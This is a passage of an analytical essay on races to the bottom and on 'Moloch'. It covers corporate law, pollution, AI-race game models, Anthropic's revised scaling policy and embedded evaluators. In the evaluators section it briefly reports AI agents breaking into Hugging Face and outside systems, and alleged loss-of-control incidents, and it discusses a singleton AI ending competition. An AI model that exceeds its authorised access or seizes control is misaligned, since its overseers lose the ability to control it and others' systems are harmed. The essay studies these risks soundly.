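For the farmers, the lake is a counterexample to natural progress that requires no theory of what is valuable. Nick Land objects that people who condemn selection judge it by standards that selection gave them, but the farmers need no standard except profit, which is what they were competing for. All thousand of them, including Mike, would vote to go back to the clean lake, even though each helped to ruin it by taking a step that made him $299 a month better off.

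## Races to the bottom, and when competition raises standards

Governments can end up in the fish farmers' position when they compete for businesses. An American company may incorporate in any state, wherever it operates. The state it picks collects fees from it and supplies the law on what its directors owe to shareholders. In the 1890s New Jersey loosened its law and earned so much from other states' companies that its neighbours began to copy it. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, companies moved to Delaware, which has led the market ever since.

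In his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), a Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores, Justice Louis Brandeis argued that the leading industrial states had dropped their old limits on corporate size because any company that disliked them could incorporate elsewhere, not because the states thought the limits were bad. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote.

### Delaware

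William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made Delaware the standard example in a 1974 article. He argued that Delaware's legislature and courts favour managers over shareholders because managers choose where a company incorporates and the state depends on revenue from incorporations. He called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

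Ralph Winter of Yale replied in 1977 that Cary had left out how investors would respond. If Delaware law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, which would then struggle to raise money. Low share prices would also make the companies cheap to take over, and the new owners would sack the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore have reason to choose a state whose law investors liked. On this argument, Delaware leads because it won a race to the top.

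Both men think states offer whatever attracts the people who choose where to incorporate. They disagree about whether managers or investors make that choice, which share prices may show. Robert Daines (2001) compared more than 4,000 listed companies between 1981 and 1996, using Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, by around 5 per cent on some estimates. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that the advantage held only for small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. The larger companies, which made up 98 per cent of his sample by size, showed no Delaware effect in any year from 1991 to 2002.

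That weakly supports Winter and doesn't support the view that Delaware law ruins shareholders. The competition may also be less intense than either man assumed. Most companies that don't choose Delaware stay in the state where they are headquartered, and Roberta Romano, another Yale law professor, notes that no other federal system has produced anything like Delaware.

Cary's supporters do have a recent case to point to. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, and other companies threatened to leave. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owner. (Defenders of the change say that the lawsuits were costing shareholders money too.)

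Tobin's q measures what a company is worth to investors. Even if Winter is completely right that Delaware law is the best for shareholders, it may still be the worst for employees, customers and neighbours, because they have no say in where companies incorporate.

### Pollution, cars and taxes

Many people defended federal pollution law with an argument like Cary's, that without it states would cut their standards to attract factories. Richard Revesz attacked this argument in 1992. Voters in a state that relaxes its air standards get the jobs but also breathe the air, so they have a reason to weigh one against the other. If they accept somewhat dirtier air for higher wages, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Revesz added that a federal floor would not end the competition, because states that can't compete by relaxing air standards can cut taxes or workplace safety rules instead.

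Revesz's defence of competition between states works only if the costs fall in the same place as the benefits. He accepted that smoke drifting over a state line is a good reason for federal rules. In the lake example, the farmers' waste always spreads, and the harm from an AI disaster probably would too, so his argument gives little support to competition between AI developers.

David Konisky (2007) tested for a race to the bottom in how vigorously US states enforced three federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. States did respond to enforcement in the states they compete with for investment. But they followed increases as well as decreases, which is not what we would expect in a race to the bottom.

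Corporate tax fits the theory better. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 and found that governments responded to each other's corporate tax cuts, most clearly in the headline rate. The average headline rate among rich countries fell from nearly 50 per cent in the early 1980s to under 35 per cent by 2001. Multinationals can easily compare tax rates when deciding where to put their profits, and they don't bear the effects of lower tax revenue on schools.

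David Vogel described the opposite movement in *Trading Up* (1995) and called it the California effect. Federal law allowed California to set stricter car emission standards than the rest of the country. Carmakers needed the California market, so they built cleaner cars, and once they had paid for the engineering they had less reason to resist the same standard elsewhere. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's. The effect requires a big market and a government willing to turn products away at the border. It works less well for standards on how goods are made, since a car with low emissions can still be built in a factory that pollutes heavily.

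### What the competition scores

Hospitals best illustrate what separates these cases. In 1991 the British government made National Health Service hospitals compete for contracts. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but nobody published hospital death rates until 1999. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to hospitals with few. Where competition was stronger, waiting times fell and more heart attack patients died.

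From 2006, patients in England could choose their hospital and see information about its quality, while the government fixed the price of each treatment. Hospitals could no longer attract patients by charging less, but they could by providing better care. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that this time death rates fell more where hospitals had more rivals, at no extra cost. Because the information and the fixed prices were both new, the studies can't separate their effects.

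So competition improves whatever decides who wins, and it sacrifices anything that takes effort and doesn't affect who wins. In Price's equation, whatever decides who wins is fitness, and the sign of the covariance depends on how fitness relates to what people want. Someone who looked only at waiting times in the 1990s would have seen steady progress. Much of the evidence for natural progress could be of this kind, since what competition improves is often what people were already measuring.

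### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which precautions slow a team down. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c-s$, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because no other team builds an AI.

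A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the others. A team with $e=0$ doesn't mind who wins, while a team with $e=1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$ and the second team lets it win, the second team can expect $s(1-e)$. To win instead, the second team has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below $s-\Delta$, and it can then expect just under $s-\Delta$. Overtaking is not worth it as long as

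$$s-\Delta\ \le\ s(1-e),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s\ \le\ \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team, so it chooses $s=\Delta/e$, or complete safety if $\Delta$ is larger than $e$.

Say the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To overtake, it would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3, which would also reduce its expected payoff to just under 0.3, so it gains nothing by trying. If the gap were 0.1 instead, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent.

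The leader wins in all these cases, as it would if both teams were completely safe. Cutting safety only stops the other team from overtaking it, so the race is a multipolar trap.

The table gives the average chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will be, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with $\mu=2$.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities public |
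|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is likely to have a rival close behind. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With $\mu=5$ and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

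Surprisingly, teams can cut safety more when they have more information. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether a cut in safety would decide the race. The cut is certain to make its own AI more dangerous, and if capabilities vary enough, the small chance that it wins the race isn't worth the added danger. Once capabilities are public, two closely matched teams know they are close, and the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were more or less ignorant of their capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test results with every new model, so the right-hand column is probably nearer the truth.

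Enmity is easier to change than capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study a promise by AI firms to share very large profits, which would make losing less bad. It writes a team's expected payoff before the race as

$$E[\text{safety}]\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}(1-e)\right)$$

With five teams, full enmity and public capabilities, this comes to about 0.07. If all five were completely safe, it would be 0.20, and the same team would win. So even teams that hate each other would gain from an agreement, if they could trust one another to keep it.

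### When rivals can respond

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so the model leaves out the threat of retaliation, which can sustain cooperation in repeated games. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes that threat. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from pausing to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fraction $g$ of full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

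The simplest case has a constant yearly risk $\lambda$ above the threshold. Let $r$ be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and $\gamma$ the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both develop at full speed. For two firms that start level at the threshold, racing forever is worth $1/(r-\gamma+\lambda)$ times current profits to each, and keeping pace with safety is worth $1/(r-g\gamma)$. Pacing is worth more to them when

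$$\lambda>(1-g)\gamma$$

If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year at full speed and safety advances half as fast, the two firms are better off pacing only if racing brings a chance of disaster above 5 per cent a year. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 39 per cent. Most people outside the firms would want them to slow down before the risk got that high, but these firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

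When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not, while the reverse is true when the risk is high. In between, both are equilibria, so the firms may race even though each would prefer that both held back. Faster progress on safety makes restraint more likely, but it doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Information has the reverse effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the one-shot race, teams used information to decide how much safety to give up. Here they can also use it to respond to a rival, as they could on the lake if a broken filter were visible. Real developers watch each other for years, so the newer result is the better guide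 to whether they should disclose their capabilities. The older result is still a reason for caution in a final sprint, when nobody has time to respond.

*To regulate or not* (2019) also models how the length of a race matters. Developers either pay for safety or skip it and move faster, and the more successful strategy spreads. Developers who skip safety win if the prize is close. If it is far off, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, so a rule that always requires caution could do harm.

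Some writers doubt that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a catastrophe more likely and provokes the rival into racing, so it isn't in a country's interest even if the rival would race anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause. The best choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from an AI that nobody controls and how uncertain the technology is, so self-interest can favour a moratorium. Both arguments seem right for a government that thinks the danger is large, but a government that thinks it small will go on racing, and its rival still has to decide how to respond.

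### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic hoped to start what it called a race to the top, in which rivals would feel pressure to adopt similar policies.

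Anthropic (2026), which announces a revision of the company's safety framework, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish one. That looks like a modest California effect, though the laws mostly require companies only to have a framework and publish it.

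The race to the top slowed where nobody could measure safety, because companies couldn't be rewarded for it, while rivals could easily see who had the better model. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about when AI becomes dangerous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and longer laboratory studies finish after more powerful models have come out.

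In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this had not yet happened. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

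A critic can fairly say that this is what a race to the bottom looks like from inside, but the 2013 model partly supports the company's argument. Suppose the leader of the two teams from before, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, pledges to be completely safe whatever happens. The second team can now win with a safety level just under 0.7, so it has less need to cut corners, and the chance of disaster falls from 40 per cent to about 30. If a third team with a capability of 0.4 joins the race, the result changes. With the leader out of contention, the second team has to worry about the third, so its safety drops to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. Anthropic's reasoning therefore holds in a crowded race, and more so if the careful team's safety research would have helped everyone, which the model leaves out.

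The commitments that replaced the promise depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. Under the first condition, Anthropic acts like the leader in the model, whose safety depends on the size of its lead. The second resembles a Filter Pact that takes effect only once everyone has signed. Neither requires a delay when the race is close and some rivals are careless, which is when the danger is greatest in the models. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but a company doesn't need a policy to do that.

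### The embedded evaluators

In September, competition between AI companies seemed to start raising standards. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that on 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Nobody had forced Altman to match Amodei's pledge, but a rival's offer had made it awkward not to, as should happen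 in a race to the top.

The terms proved harder to match than the announcement. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said that it redacts confidential information.

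Anthropic named Faculty, which Accenture owns, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

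OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the agreements to its White House commitments, and reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

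The agreements let outsiders see more than they could before, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, none of which a customer could check. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on several grounds. Transluce has six weeks, and METR will examine one large training run, a narrower task than the one it had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that the access is "nothing like employee level". He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

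This is roughly what one would expect if the public can see whether a company has evaluators but can't easily see what they are allowed to do. The company's reputation then benefits from the pledge, mostly regardless of its detailed terms. One of the November terms could change that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six, who will spend four months at OpenAI, may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told them, they can report the refusal. If other evaluators get the same right, journalists and regulators will be able to compare how much companies let outsiders see.

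## Scott Alexander's "Moloch" and what the name covers

Fish farmers, state legislatures and AI companies may each have to give up something they value to keep up with their rivals. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, called this predicament "Moloch", a name that many people writing about AI now use. The essay is long and strange, with digressions on Las Vegas and H. P. Lovecraft, and readers tend to remember its mood better than its argument.

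### A question from Ginsberg

In his poem "Howl" (1956), Allen Ginsberg asks what smashed the skulls of the best minds of his generation, and answers that it was Moloch, a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom people sacrifice children. Alexander turns this into a question about institutions, asking who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. He recalls a scene from the scripture of a joke religion in which a man complains to a goddess that people keep hurting each other although nobody wants it, and she replies that in that case they should stop.

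To show why they might not be able to, Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens hate this, but they continue because the others would kill the first person to stop.

He then lists fourteen cases that are closer to real life, including the fish farms. In a dollar auction, the two highest bidders pay their bids, but only the highest gets the dollar. Someone who has bid 95 cents and is outbid at a dollar loses 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05, so the bidding can go far past a dollar. In the two-income trap, parents take second jobs to afford houses near good schools. Other parents do the same, prices rise, and each family ends up with the house it would have had anyway and less time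 at home.

Alexander draws a general principle from these cases. People compete for something, and a chance comes up to get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, while those who refuse die out. Once everyone left has made it, none has an advantage over the others and all are worse off than before. He expects this to repeat until they have sacrificed every other value they can.

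### The island of rats

The purest case in the essay is an island where a few clever rats find plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Each pair has a dozen children. Within a few generations there are ten thousand rats, the most the island can feed, and some of each new generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it goes extinct. Rats who limit their families or try to save the island's nuts for later die out too.

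Even a small reproductive advantage is enough for the sect to replace the artists, without any rat deciding that art is a waste of time. Suppose the sect begins as one rat in a thousand and leaves 5 per cent more descendants per generation than the artists do. It becomes the majority after about 142 generations, and after about 330 only one rat in ten thousand is an artist.

This works only if children take after their parents, as another of Alexander's examples shows. Members of the Quiverfull movement are conservative Christians who try to have as many children as possible. Supporters calculate that if they are 2 per cent of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they will be the majority within three generations. The arithmetic is right, since their numbers would quadruple each generation. But according to one of the movement's own articles, 80 per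 cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If the movement loses that many, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children stay to replace two parents, and it shrinks. A computer program that copies itself doesn't have this problem, because its copies are exact.

### Four restraints

Since art still exists, something must have held the process back. Alexander names four things, and thinks technology will weaken each of them.

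One is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more than they can eat, until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks humanity is in a similar period of plenty. The economist Robin Hanson calls this period the dream time, in which people can spend time on art and philosophy without losing to those who don't. It would end if people could create new competitors much faster than new resources.

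Physical limits are another restraint. An owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so cruelty eventually becomes unprofitable. Alexander relies here on the historian John Moes, who thought slavery in the American South was unusually cruel and probably inefficient. That is debatable. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in 1974 that gang labour on southern plantations was more productive than free farming. If they were right, owners could be far crueller than Moes believed before it reduced their profits. In any case, Alexander expects drugs, tracking devices and finally robots to remove this limit.

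A comment on a later post about the essay extends this idea from bodies to minds. Polar bears have thick fur because the Arctic is cold. If it warmed, they would eventually lose the fur, because it takes resources to grow. Conscious thought might similarly exist only to handle situations that habit can't, so minds with good enough habits could do without it. This is speculation, but it illustrates how removing a hardship could also remove something people value.

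People are also protected when competitors have to satisfy human wants, as they often do. The owner of an Ethiopian coffee plantation may be desperate to cut costs, but Americans must still want to drink the coffee and Ethiopians must be willing to pick it. Alexander describes how this protection can fail. A pesticide might make customers ill without their knowing why. A baby boom might leave five workers competing for each job, or a robot might replace them all. The protection also doesn't cover anyone who neither buys nor picks coffee, such as a tribe whose burial ground lies under the plantation. If robots can do every job, most people will have nothing to sell, and so no money to buy things.

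The fourth restraint, coordination, is the only one Alexander calls a good reason for hope. He means agreements with some form of enforcement, from laws to students shunning a classmate for cheating. The people who run these institutions compete too, for votes or promotion, and can fall into traps of their own. Technology helps people organise, but it also gives them ways to trade that no government can trace or stop. Alexander adds that coordination works only when the coordinators have most of the force, which they would not have against a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person.

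### Gnon and the Gardener

Nick Land, who regards the growth of intelligence as the only lasting purpose, calls nature's selective order Gnon. The name is the initials of "Nature and Nature's God", reversed and with one letter changed. He argues that a society that ignores nature's laws, for instance by supporting people who could not survive alone, will decline, so people should submit to those laws.

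Alexander replies that submission doesn't work. He accepts that "If you don't work, you die," but points out that people who work also die. Obeying might help someone outlast a neighbour for a while, but the process that favoured them may destroy them in its next round.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes for a reward, but Land doesn't offer one, so Alexander's disagreement with him is mainly about values.

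Another blogger, Warg Franklin, wanted to tame Gnon instead. *Notes From Moloch*, a reader's selection from the essay, quotes him describing the aim of civilisation as turning the savage into a "civilized gardener", if necessary only inside "a small walled garden". Alexander says he agrees with this perhaps more than he has ever agreed with anyone, but he rejects the walled garden. A society that gives up dangerous technology still has neighbours who haven't, with their own armies, diseases and cheap goods. It can lose to them, copy them, or spend more and more on defence until little remains of what it wanted to protect.

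The garden therefore has to cover the whole universe, and Alexander wants a Gardener over it that optimises for human values. He thinks monarchy comes closest to this among ordinary governments, because a monarch has already won and can ignore incentives. Real monarchs are a poor example, because they depend on generals and tax collectors, and many have had brothers who wanted the throne.

Alexander's Gardener would be a machine. He draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that a machine able to design better machines might improve so quickly that nobody could catch up. It would then be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single top-level decision-maker able to prevent competition that would threaten it. If it also shared human values, it could end the competition permanently. Alexander thinks humanity would be doomed if several such machines arrived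 together.

The proposal therefore requires one system to get far ahead and to have the right values. It also gives everyone a strong reason to race and, as in the 2013 racing model, to cut back on safety, because few people would be comfortable with a rival choosing which system controls the universe.

### One name for several processes

Alexander's cases fall into at least three groups, and different remedies suit them.

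| What happens | Cases from the essay | Who minds | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the competitors sacrifice something and stay in the game | Arms races, second jobs, dollar auctions | All of them | A binding agreement |
| Those who refuse the sacrifice disappear | Rats, cancer, farmers displacing hunter-gatherers | The losers, while they last | Limits on the winners |
| Things stay bad without getting worse | Scientific journals, college admissions, Congress | Often most people involved | A change of rules for everyone at once |

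Alexander separates the cases in the bottom row from the others because, he says, the competition in them isn't intense enough for a race to the bottom. For example, a journal that insisted on stricter statistics would publish fewer exciting results than its rivals, so none wants to go first, but no journal has to keep lowering its standards to survive.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's criticism of the essay concerns the top two rows. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025, he said that the essay "doesn't distinguish adequately" between negative-sum dynamics and competition that puts good values at a disadvantage even when nothing is wasted. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so the difficulty is making promises that hold. Carlsmith calls this easier said than done, but he regards it as the easier problem because nobody wants the bad outcome. If one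 competitor likes what the other dreads, there is no deal that would leave both better off. He compares cooperating with such a rival to cooperating with a leopard.

The same case can move from one row to another, as the lake does once pollution starts to bankrupt the farmers who keep their filters. Timing matters even more for the rats. In the first generations almost all of them love art, and they could save it by agreeing to limit births and punish anyone who cheats. A hundred and fifty generations later it is too late, because most rats have never cared about art and the artists have nothing to offer them in return for limiting births.

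Some of what Alexander calls Moloch involves no race. In the country of electric shocks, nobody gains an advantage over anyone else. The threat of punishment makes people follow a bad rule, though a similar threat could keep the fish farmers using their filters. Alexander thinks Las Vegas, which he finds both glorious and shameful, exists largely because of a quirk in how brains respond to rewards. One of the two futures he fears most is a single superintelligence that turns everything into paper clips, and it would have no competitors to make an agreement with. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Mazes Sequence Roundup* makes the general point that strong enough optimisation destroys whatever it isn't aimed at, with or without competition.

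Later users have mostly narrowed the word. The former poker champion Liv Boeree, on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2023, described Moloch as a god of "unhealthy competition or negative sum games", which fits only the top row of the table. The "MOLOCH world" in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* is a future with many competing AIs, where the middle row is at least as worrying.

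Not everyone regards the middle row as a trap. The other future Alexander fears comes from Hanson's work on ems, computer emulations of human minds. Ems could copy and edit themselves, and might edit out everything that doesn't help them work, eventually including consciousness. Alexander calls this Hanson's nightmare but admits that Hanson doesn't see it as one. In *Earth: A Status Report*, Hanson accepts that evolution will go on changing his descendants, "including as needed their values". He and Alexander could agree on every fact about the process and still disagree about whether anyone should stop it.

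The name is useful because people tend to look for a villain behind a bad outcome, and often make the mistake of blaming someone who didn't choose it. Alexander says that no demon is involved, but he uses the image of one to make it obvious that nobody is in charge. A factory owner may pay badly because he is greedy, or because he would go bankrupt if he paid more, and replacing him would help only in the first case.

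But it can also be used to excuse too much. In his reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón points out that many sweatshop owners seem not to care much about their workers. If so, they are getting what they want, and there is no coordination failure to explain. One test is whether an owner would welcome a law that made him and all his competitors raise wages, as an owner in a trap should. The same test can be applied to an AI company that says its rivals leave it no choice.

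### "And" and "or"

Alexander's principle applies to values that competitors can trade for an advantage, and his critics doubt that every value can be traded this way. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2013 racing model, replied to the essay by asking whether success in a competition depends on either of two things or on both.

His example is an election that rewards both appearance and substance. To put numbers on it, let a campaign spend a share $a$ of its budget on appearance and the rest on substance, and suppose appearance is twice as effective. If either will do, its votes are proportional to

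$$2a+(1-a)=1+a$$

so it should spend everything on appearance. If voters demand both, and the weaker of the two sets the limit, its votes are proportional to

$$\min(2a,\;1-a)$$

This is highest at $a=1/3$, where two-thirds of the budget goes to substance. Fiercer competition pushes campaigns more strongly towards spending two-thirds on substance and never below it, so a value can survive any amount of pressure if winning requires it.

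Armstrong also expects technology to bring more information, which makes some sacrifices unprofitable. A plantation, for example, can get away with using a toxic pesticide only until a journalist finds out. Commenters on his post were less sure. One noted that the American food industry had lobbied for laws to stop activists from filming how it treats animals. Another replied that such laws are themselves an example of coordination, which is a fair reason to doubt that coordination is always good.

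Armstrong thinks even the ems could turn out better than Alexander fears. If people could extract the useful parts of an emulated mind and combine them into a worker that felt nothing, and if humans owned these workers, the economy would run on unconscious machines much as it does now. Armstrong thinks this might take only a little coordination. But the owners would also have to hold on to their workers, and those who spend money on things other than growth might struggle to do so against rivals who don't.

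One commenter raised a similar problem for whole societies. Customers may limit how bad a product can get, but a society that keeps some resources spare may still lose to one that uses everything it has to conquer its neighbours.

### Whether every price must be paid

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to an instinct he thinks Alexander's essay encourages, that people must make any sacrifice they can to become more competitive. He goes through Alexander's cases and finds that the disasters mostly haven't happened. Poison doesn't keep getting into coffee. Most countries spend a modest share of their income on their armies. Many families buy houses they can comfortably afford, and most people die of something other than cancer.

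His follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, states the objection as a deduction. Perfect competition would destroy everything except what people compete on. Much else that is valuable remains, so competition is not perfect. Economists call a market perfectly competitive when it has many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, and free entry and exit. Price then falls to the cost of making one more unit, and producers have nothing left to spend on anything else. Hardly any real market meets all these conditions. For example, a baker with a good location or loyal customers can charge slightly more than a rival and close on Sundays.

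Mowshowitz thinks the worst cases often come from people who expected to escape competition. Ride-hailing companies lost money for years in the hope of dominating a market later, but too many of them tried this at once. He also argues that a society with no slack stops raising children and repairing its roads, and then some shock destroys it.

Ricón's reply on Nintil takes a similar approach to the examples. Someone in the country of electric shocks could tell their family over dinner that the rules are mad, and since families rarely kill one another, the idea could spread. A dollar auction ends if one bidder explains how it works. PayPal and its rival X.com exhausted themselves competing, then merged in 2000. Ricón adds that companies differ from evolving animals because people can foresee a shortage and prepare for it.

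These points refute the gloomiest reading of the essay, which Alexander invited by writing that businesses have no choice about their practices. They are weaker against the argument itself. Coffee is safe partly because of food inspectors, and the immune system, as Alexander mentions, destroys many cells that would become cancers. These are examples of the restraints he describes, and they don't show how long those restraints will last.

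The argument has a further gap that neither critic dwells on. Perfect competition alone doesn't reduce workers to bare survival. If a hundred identical plantations compete for fifty workers, wages will be high, however ruthless the owners are. Wages fall to subsistence only if more workers keep appearing whenever pay rises above it, which is the Malthusian trap that rich countries have escaped. Population growth also ended the good times on the island, where each pair had a dozen children.

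### When the slack runs out

Alexander's best answer to his critics is that he was writing mainly about the future. He agrees that people have slack now and explains why. But he predicts that they will lose it, and examples of things going well today can't disprove that prediction.

Mowshowitz mostly concedes this. He says his reassurance wouldn't hold against an AI with general human-level ability or any other very strong optimiser, and he limits his case to nearer problems. He also accepts that an advanced and unchanging world might no longer suffer the shocks that bring down societies without slack.

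How soon the slack could run out depends on how fast competitors multiply. Suppose the world's resources could keep a thousand times the present population barely alive. The population would reach that limit after about ten doublings. Humans doubling every 25 years would take 250 years to get there, while AIs doubling every month would take ten months.

Real AIs need chips and electricity, so they can't multiply much faster than people or other machines can supply these. New power stations also add to the resources available. Humanity got its slack because output has grown faster than population over the past two centuries, and an economy run by AIs might keep this up for a long time. It can't do so forever on a finite planet, or even in a finite galaxy, unless somebody limits the number of competitors.

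## How fitness and value come apart

Once competitors have no slack, they gradually lose whatever lowers their fitness. This could take three weeks or ten thousand years, depending on how much it reduces fitness and how quickly the competitors multiply. The full form of Price's equation gives the exact relation.

### A trait with a cost

Let $z_i$ be how much variant $i$ has of some trait, such as the hours a day it spends on music, and let $w_i$ be the number of copies it leaves in the next period. If $\Delta z_i$ is the average difference between those copies and the original, the population's average changes by

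$$\Delta\bar{z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}}+\frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The first part is selection, which is negative if more musical variants leave fewer copies. The second part is imperfect copying, for example when musical parents have children who can't sing.

Biologists often write the covariance as $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$, where $\beta$ is the slope of fitness against the trait, or the number of extra copies associated with one more unit of the trait. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) describes a study that compared the length of male bullfrogs with their number of mates. The researchers took the slope as evidence that sexual selection favoured larger males.

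Selection therefore can't reduce a trait that lowers fitness as long as everyone has the same amount of it, because the variance is then zero. The trait starts to decline when a variant without it appears. The slope also can't separate a trait's effect on fitness from the effects of other traits that correlate with it. If musical variants are more inventive than the rest, they may leave more copies even though making music lowers their fitness.

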